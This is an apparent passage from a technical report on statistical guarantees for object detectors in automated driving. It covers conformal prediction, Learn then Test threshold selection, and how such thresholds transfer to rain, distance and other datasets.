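An interval based on how much detectors disagree can miss the truth, because detectors can agree and still be wrong. Suppose five detectors put the left edge of a signal at 100, 101, 101, 102 and 101 pixels, while its true position is 90. All five learned from the same images and make the same mistake, so the interval misses the edge by a wide margin. Similarly, a Bayesian interval contains the truth at the stated rate only if the model and the approximation are good enough, which a finite amount of data cannot guarantee.

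*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a comparison by Timans and colleagues on COCO. With a target of 90%, conformal boxes contained 88% of the detected objects, while boxes from a deep ensemble contained only 21%. Developers can use conformal prediction to correct the ensemble's boxes. They divide each calibration error by the uncertainty that the model estimated for that object, then find the required multiple in the usual way. If the multiple is 3, an edge with an estimated uncertainty of 2 pixels gets a margin of 6 pixels, and one with 10 pixels gets 30. The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty estimates are bad, but the boxes may then be very large.

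Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, tested this idea on three driving datasets. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout need too much computation for many vehicles, so the researchers trained one network to estimate both the position of each edge and the noise in it. The enlarged boxes fitted the objects more closely than boxes with fixed margins. On KITTI, the average IoU with the true box rose from 75% to 80%.

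Ries and colleagues accepted an error rate of 10% for each edge, so at least one of the four edges may fail in up to 40% of boxes, and the guarantee for a whole box is only 60%. The measured coverage was 72% to 75% with fixed margins and 69% to 72% with adapted ones, so the adapted margins fit more closely partly because they covered slightly fewer objects. A 90% guarantee for the whole box would require an error rate of 2.5% per edge, and therefore larger boxes. It would still apply only to objects that the detector had found.

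One of the three datasets, CODA, differed from the detector's training images. The guarantee still held there because the team also calibrated on CODA. The proof behind conformal methods requires the calibration data to match the data encountered in use, but the training data can differ.

### Which documents ask for this?

None of the binding requirements in the earlier cases mentions conformal prediction. The closest document is DIN SPEC 92005, *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning*, which DIN (2024) published in March 2024. According to DIN, this voluntary consortium specification contains general guidance and requirements for developing and using methods for quantifying uncertainty.

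The specification's requirements and recommendations include separate clauses on statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence. It lists runtime monitoring as one use of uncertainty estimates, and it distinguishes methods that work with any model from those built for a particular one. Conformal prediction would belong to the first group, but no heading in the specification names it, and the example on traffic signs uses a different method, the uncertainty wrapper.

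The choice of example is unsurprising, since Michael Kläs was deputy chairman of the consortium, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* (2024). He helped develop uncertainty wrappers and co-wrote the stop-sign calculation described at the start. A wrapper is a separate model around the network. It uses a decision tree to sort each image into a group by factors such as rain, and reports an upper limit on that group's error rate at a stated confidence level.

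A wrapper leaves the network's output unchanged and estimates how likely it is to be wrong, which helps in deciding whether a car should slow down. Conformal prediction instead changes the output to meet an error rate fixed in advance, which suits the program that has to read a railway signal from part of an image.

Conformal methods could also help meet some requirements from the earlier cases. Hawkins requires the detector to place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Developers could measure the position errors on held-out signs and calculate the margin that contains 95% of them. If that margin were 3 metres, they would know that the detector fails the requirement and by how much.

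Developers could use conformal risk control to choose the score threshold for the missed-pedestrian targets derived under ISO 21448, but they would still need a discouraging amount of data, almost as much as before. The guarantee would also hold only on average, whereas an assessor may want a confidence level.

IEC 62998 is the best match. It sets a minimum probability that the true value lies within the sensor's stated interval. The mail robot's interval of ±99 mm had 99.9% coverage only if the errors followed a normal distribution. With 999 independent readings taken under the same conditions, the manufacturer could drop that assumption and use the largest error as half the interval's width. Coverage of 99.999% would require 99,999 such readings.

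## LiDAR detection: does a threshold still hold in rain or at a distance?

The guarantees for railway signals hold only if the detector later meets the same mix of conditions as in its calibration data. That can't be assumed for a car, because the weather changes and objects appear at every distance. In October 2026, Patel and Jung tested whether a threshold chosen in one condition still works in another, using a detector for LiDAR, the laser scanners that produce point clouds. The threshold failed in several conditions when they counted each point cloud as independent evidence. Counting whole recordings instead is sounder, but in almost every case the two well-known driving datasets were then too small to show whether the threshold still worked.

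### Four networks and two measures of uncertainty

Patel and Jung trained four copies of PointPillars, the network that Salay and colleagues used for stopped vehicles, each from a different random start. The system merges overlapping boxes from the four networks and keeps a merged box only if at least three of them contributed to it. Two indicators then describe how uncertain each detection is:

- The spatial indicator is 1 minus the average intersection over union (IoU) between pairs of boxes. If the boxes overlap by 0.85 on average, it is 0.15.
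- The existence indicator is 1 minus the average confidence score, with a score of zero for a network that found nothing. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 from three networks and no box from the fourth give 0.4.

If the chosen indicator is above a threshold, the system rejects the detection and does not pass it to the car's motion planner. A lower threshold removes more phantom cars, but also more real ones.

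The performance target limits the false acceptance proportion, averaged over frames (one point cloud each). In each frame, this proportion is the share of accepted detections that are wrong, meaning that they do not match an annotated car with an IoU of at least 0.5. Suppose the system accepts ten detections in one frame, one of which is wrong, then a single wrong detection in the second frame and no detections in the third. The proportions are 10%, 100% and 0%, so the average is 37%, although two of the 11 accepted detections (18%) are wrong.

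The third frame shows a weakness of this measure, since a system that rejects everything gets a perfect result. Patel and Jung therefore also report retention, the share of correct detections that a threshold keeps.

### Learn then Test

To choose the thresholds, Patel and Jung used a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learn then Test*. As applied here, it has three steps:

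1. Before looking at the calibration results, list the candidate thresholds in order, starting with the strictest.
2. For each candidate, calculate a p-value, which limits the probability of seeing such a low error rate by luck if the true rate were above the limit.
3. Go through the list and stop at the first candidate whose p-value is above the accepted error probability. Use the last one that passed.

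With an average error R over n frames and a limit a, the p-value is the smaller of these two numbers:

e^(−n × h), where h = R ln(R/a) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − a))

e × P(X ≤ nR, rounded up)

X is the number of errors in n independent trials with an error rate of a. The formula for h applies when R is below a. If there are no errors, the first number is (1 − a)ⁿ, as in the zero-failure bound.

The next table shows made-up results for 500 frames, with a limit of 10% and an accepted error probability of 5%.

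| Threshold | Average share of wrong detections | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5% | Below 0.001 | Passes |
| 0.15 | 6% | 0.003 | Passes |
| 0.20 | 7% | 0.03 | Passes and becomes the chosen threshold |
| 0.25 | 8% | 0.2 | Fails, so the test stops |
| 0.30 | 7% | 0.03 | Too late in the list |

If developers tested many bad thresholds separately, a few would pass by chance. When they test in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, they can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the list passes, which has a probability of at most 5%.

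Learn then Test lets developers be 95% confident in the particular threshold they chose, whereas conformal risk control's guarantee holds only on average. It also works when a stricter threshold sometimes raises the error rate. This can happen with the false acceptance proportion, because a stricter threshold may remove a correct detection and keep a wrong one.

### Moving the threshold to another condition

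Learn then Test assumes that the calibration frames are independent and come from the same distribution as later ones. Patel and Jung applied the chosen threshold unchanged in a different condition and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance proportion there. They compared this interval with the limit, which is 10% in these examples.

| Interval | Outcome | What should follow |
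|---|---|---|
| 4% to 8% | Applicable | Use the threshold, provided that enough real cars still reach the planner |
| 12% to 20% | Not applicable | Choose a new threshold, restrict where the car drives or add another safeguard |
| 7% to 13% | Not determined | Record more data and treat the condition as unverified |

If the data are independent, a result of "applicable" or "not applicable" is wrong with a probability of at most 2.5%. A safety case that relies on several such results has to divide the accepted error probability among them.

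The study compared near objects with far ones, clear weather with rain, and the KITTI dataset with nuScenes, whose validation set has 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. The boundary between near and far was about 35 metres in KITTI and 21 metres in nuScenes. The comparison between datasets served as a control because the sensor, location and trained detector changed along with the dataset.

Patel and Jung fixed their limits before calculating any outcome. The targets were 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, with looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. No threshold passed the selection at 0.1% or 0.01%, which left three limits (1%, 5% and 10%). Each limit was applied to 16 transfers (four pairs of conditions, in both directions and with both indicators) using five random divisions of the data, giving 240 outcomes.

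With frames counted as independent, 168 of the 240 outcomes were classed as either "applicable" or "not applicable". The clearest failure at the 1% limit was in the control, where a threshold for the spatial indicator chosen on nuScenes exceeded the limit on KITTI in all five divisions. Two changes of distance also exceeded it, one in a single division and the other in three. No change of weather exceeded it, but for the spatial indicator the researchers had found no threshold that met the limit in rain, and in clear weather they had found one in only two divisions.

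Thresholds set at near range and applied at far range, or set in clear weather and applied in rain, failed to meet the 10% limit in at least four of five divisions for at least one indicator. Thresholds moved from the harder condition to the easier one always met the limit.

When a threshold chosen in one condition met the 1% limit in another, it kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Even thresholds chosen and used in the same condition typically kept no more than a third. A carmaker could therefore report that its detector meets the 1% limit in a new condition even though the system discards most of the cars it correctly detects.

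### 6,019 frames or 150 recordings?

Annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart. If the detector mistakes a parked trailer for a car in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, because the trailer, the weather and the viewing angle have hardly changed. A 20-second scene may therefore contain 40 wrong detections that all have the same cause.

A standard approximation shows how much evidence remains. If each recording has m frames and the errors of any two frames in it have a correlation of r, then n frames are worth about

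n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames, or about 40 per scene.

| Correlation within a scene | Equivalent number of independent frames |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,019 |
| 0.1 | About 1,200 |
| 0.5 | About 290 |
| 1 | 150 |

Patel and Jung did not measure this correlation, though they plan to. Even 150 may be too high, because several nuScenes scenes come from the same continuous drive and share the vehicle, the day and the weather.

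Splitting frames at random causes a second problem, because neighbouring frames can end up on opposite sides of the split. The developers then choose a threshold using one frame and test it on an almost identical frame recorded half a second later.

The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with whole recordings, averaging the values over each recording's frames. This time only five of the 240 outcomes were decided, all on nuScenes at the 10% limit, and in all five the threshold met the limit. No threshold provably failed, so the failures in the frame count are warnings rather than established results.

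*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats the same 150 scenes in a similar way. It calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole scenes at random instead of single frames.

The datasets were smaller than the zero-failure bound requires. At a 1% limit, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 independent recordings with no wrong detections among those accepted. Testing that threshold takes another 368, because the test uses an error probability of 2.5% instead of 5%. The developers need both sets for every condition.

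| | Recordings for choosing | Recordings for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Needed at a 1% limit | 299 | 368 |
| Needed at a 10% limit | 29 | 36 |
| Available in nuScenes, all weather | 68 | 67 |
| Available in nuScenes, rain | 9 to 12 | 9 to 12 |
| Available in KITTI | 20 to 22 | About 21 |

With 12 rainy scenes and no errors, the lowest limit that the developers could use for choosing a threshold is 22%.

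The 667 recordings required for rain at a 1% limit last 20 seconds each, so they come to less than four hours of driving. But the developers would have to collect them on many different days and roads, and a single wrong detection would raise the number required.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023), which extends conformal prediction to grouped data, notes that study designers can often choose between taking a few measurements from each of many groups and taking many measurements from each of a few groups. Many short recordings are better for showing that a detector meets a strict limit, because labelling more frames from the same drive does not increase the number of recordings.

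### Why the usual measure missed the rain

Researchers often judge an uncertainty indicator by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A threshold can stop working even when the AUROC does not fall, and here the AUROC fell only with distance.

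| Change | Indicator | AUROC | Share of wrong detections before applying the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

The indicator separated correct from wrong detections as well in rain as in clear weather, but a larger share of the detections in rain were wrong. For example, a threshold might keep 80% of correct detections and 22% of wrong ones in any weather. Out of 100 detections in clear weather, it would accept about 54 correct and 7 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted detections would be wrong. In rain, it would accept about 46 correct and 9 wrong ones, raising the wrong share to 17%. Patel and Jung measured the same rise, from 12% to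 17%, for a threshold chosen at the 10% limit.

The false acceptance proportion rose even more, from 9% to 17%, because the distribution of wrong detections across frames also changed. A wrong detection raises the average most when the system accepts few other detections in the same frame.

The uncertainty values were on different scales in the two datasets. A correct detection typically had a spatial uncertainty of 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, so a threshold suited to nuScenes was too lenient on KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%. The AUROC could not show this because, like average precision, it depends only on the order of the values.

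The result for rain comes from only 24 scenes, which Patel and Jung identified by the word "rain" in the scene descriptions. This label does not distinguish a downpour from drizzle, or falling rain from a wet road. The rainy scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so the study does not show that rain caused the change.

### Real cars that never reach the planner

A limit on false acceptances does not restrict how many cars the system misses or rejects. On nuScenes, the detections left after the vote matched 39.8% of annotated cars, a total that includes distant and barely visible ones. If a threshold then keeps 29% of those detections, about 12% of the annotated cars reach the planner. On KITTI, where the detections left after the vote matched 85.8% of annotated cars, keeping the same share would leave about 25%.

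Patel and Jung therefore call for a second performance target, the minimum share of annotated cars that reach the planner. Developers can derive it from the same acceptance criterion and test it with the same kind of interval, using enough recordings for its own limit. For many functions, this second target should be stricter because a miss is often the more dangerous error.

Learn then Test can handle both targets together. For each threshold, developers calculate one p-value for wrong detections and another for missed cars, and use the larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated this on everyday photographs with three requirements for object detection. One was to find at least half of the objects on average, which is far looser than a safety function would need.

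Strict targets may be impossible to meet with any threshold. A threshold can only remove detections, so none could make the nuScenes detector find more than 39.8% of annotated cars. The developers would have to improve the detector or add a second sensor.

That figure is poor partly because Patel and Jung trained the nuScenes networks for only about half the usual time. They also list other limitations. They tested one network design, one way of estimating uncertainty and one class of object. Some detections counted as wrong may be real cars that nobody annotated, and others would be correct under nuScenes's own matching rule. The merged detections all start from the first network's boxes, so a car that this network misses is lost even if the other three find it. They did not derive their limits from a tolerable number of accidents, and they regard rain and distance only as potential triggering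 conditions.

### A limit on misses in fog and at night

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, from November 2026, addresses the opposite error, missed objects. It uses conformal risk control to choose a confidence threshold that limits the average share of missed objects to 20%. The detector is YOLOv8, a camera network, used without retraining.

The first test used a single threshold for all weather in DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. In fog, the detector missed 25.1% of objects and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. With a separate threshold for each type of weather, the miss rate stayed between 18.8% and 19.4%. The effect was larger on BDD100K, a collection of driving images from the United States, where a threshold calibrated on clear days gave a miss rate between 28% and 36% at night.

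Calibrating each condition separately solved the problem for misses but produced the false alarms mentioned earlier, up to 117 per image at night. A lower limit on misses would produce even more. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at the lowest score used, so no threshold could reduce the miss rate below that.

The method also requires the car to select the right threshold for the conditions. The researchers tried to recognise the weather from the camera image, but their estimators could not reliably identify fog. A car that classifies fog as clear weather would apply the wrong threshold, and its guarantee would no longer hold. Patel and Jung similarly point out that a developer would have to include errors in the rain signal in the overall error allowance. Distance is easier to determine because the car can read it from the detected box.

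To give developers control over false alarms, the researchers propose a setting λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. A second model estimates the probability p that each box shows a real object, and the system keeps the box if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If one miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the system keeps every box with a probability of at least 1/11, or 9.1%. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the estimated probabilities also depend on the weather. In fog, 17% of the boxes near that cut-off were real, so the system would discard some boxes it should have kept. The researchers plan to add a guaranteed miss rate for each condition by calibrating λ itself.

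### Weighting each situation by how often it occurs

Both studies give a result for each condition, but a safety case also needs a result for the vehicle's use as a whole. Herd and colleagues obtain both kinds of result with CUBICS, their method for weighting results by how often each situation occurs. In their main trial, they counted the people that a camera detector found in BDD100K images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Share found |
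|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

The overall figure is almost the same as the clear-day figure, so it hides the poor result in fog. With only 22 people, the true share in fog could be from about 8% to 45%, even if each person counts as an independent observation. Several of them may have been in the same image, which would make the range wider.

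Herd and colleagues took the frequency of each situation from the dataset, so their weighted estimate is also 65.3%. But its uncertainty is about 21 times that of the pooled figure, because it includes uncertainty about the rare situations and how often they occur. A carmaker would have to replace these frequencies with figures for the region where the car will drive.

With very little data, an estimate depends mostly on the initial assumption, normally that success and failure are equally likely. The dataset had only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates a 33% chance of detecting such a truck, with very high uncertainty. An engineer who read only the estimate might think that the detector is more reliable for trucks in fog at night than for people in fog at dawn.

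The researchers acknowledge that the estimate for a situation can also hide differences within it, for example if the detector misses people in dark clothing at night. Dividing the situations further would help but leave less data for each. The method also gives old and new observations equal weight, so its estimates may lag if performance changes. It cannot account for situations that are not on the list.

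Even when the error rate in each condition is known, the same rate may affect safety differently from one condition to another. In their safety case, Salay and colleagues allow the link between single-frame errors and dangerous sequences of errors to vary with the condition. For instance, if rain makes missed detections last for more frames in a row, the same miss rate per frame could cause more accidents.

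### When data from the new condition are scarce

Developers who have few recordings from a condition have several options, but each requires some other knowledge.

| Remedy | Data from the new condition | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A separate threshold | Enough labelled recordings | A reliable signal of the current condition |
| One threshold for all conditions | Enough labelled recordings from each | Acceptance that it may reject more correct detections in easy conditions |
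| Reweighting | Many recordings, but no labels | The same chance of error for the same input |
| A bound on the loss | None in principle | A limit on how much the conditions differ |

Patel and Jung tried a single threshold for near and far objects, chosen to pass in both conditions. It was never shown to exceed the limit, but it kept fewer correct detections at short range than a threshold chosen for that range.

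Reweighting makes old calibration data resemble the new mix of conditions. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration example by how likely such an input is in use, divided by how likely it was in calibration. They tested this on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. After the inputs changed, unweighted intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 82.2% of the time. With the correct weights, the intervals contained it 90.8% of the time.

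Suppose it rained in 100 of 1,000 independent calibration recordings, but will rain in half of all future drives. Each rainy recording gets a weight of 5 and each clear one a weight of about 0.56. A common estimate of how much data this leaves is

(Σw)² / Σw²

which gives about 360 recordings here instead of 1,000. If the calibration set contained no rain at all, no weight could make up for it.

The weights can also come from unlabelled recordings, which are easy to collect. However, the method assumes that the same input is equally likely to lead to an error in both conditions. In Patel and Jung's rainy scenes, a detection with a given uncertainty was apparently more likely to be wrong than in clear weather, so weights based only on the uncertainty would not have corrected the threshold.

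*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers label shift, in which the mix of outcomes changes but each outcome looks the same as before. That describes the rainy scenes better, but to use it the developers would have to know the share of wrong detections in rain. The most direct way to find out is to label rainy recordings.

Reweighting requires more calibration data when a group is rare in that data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example in which a group makes up 0.05% of the calibration data but 1% of later cases, so each of its members gets a weight of about 21. Earlier bounds were as loose as if the whole calibration set were 21 times smaller. With an accepted error rate of 5%, Pournaderi reduces this factor to about five. But the improvement depends on the group being rarer than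 the accepted errors. At an accepted error rate of 0.1%, which is still lenient for a safety function, the factor would be 21 again.

Researchers have extended reweighting to limits on quantities such as the false acceptance proportion. Pournaderi describes Almeida and colleagues' weighted version of Learn then Test. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers errors that can either rise or fall as the threshold increases, but its method requires a known maximum for the weights.

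Without suitable weights, developers can still limit the damage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove that the loss of coverage is at most

Σ wᵢDᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

The developers choose the weights wᵢ in advance, for example to favour recent recordings. Dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data would change if recording i and the new one swapped places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For independent recordings, Dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the old and new conditions.

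*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies the same idea to average losses such as miss rates. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, weighting lowered the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6% in a simulation with sudden changes, bringing it under the 20% limit.

The bound is of little use for strict error limits. If the rise in false acceptances from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain is accurate, the distance between the two conditions is at least 0.08. At that distance, the bound allows a loss of about 15 percentage points, so a guarantee of at most 1% error in clear weather would weaken to at most 16% in rain. The true distance may be larger, and measuring it would require recordings made in rain. Developers with enough labelled recordings of this kind can test the threshold on them directly.
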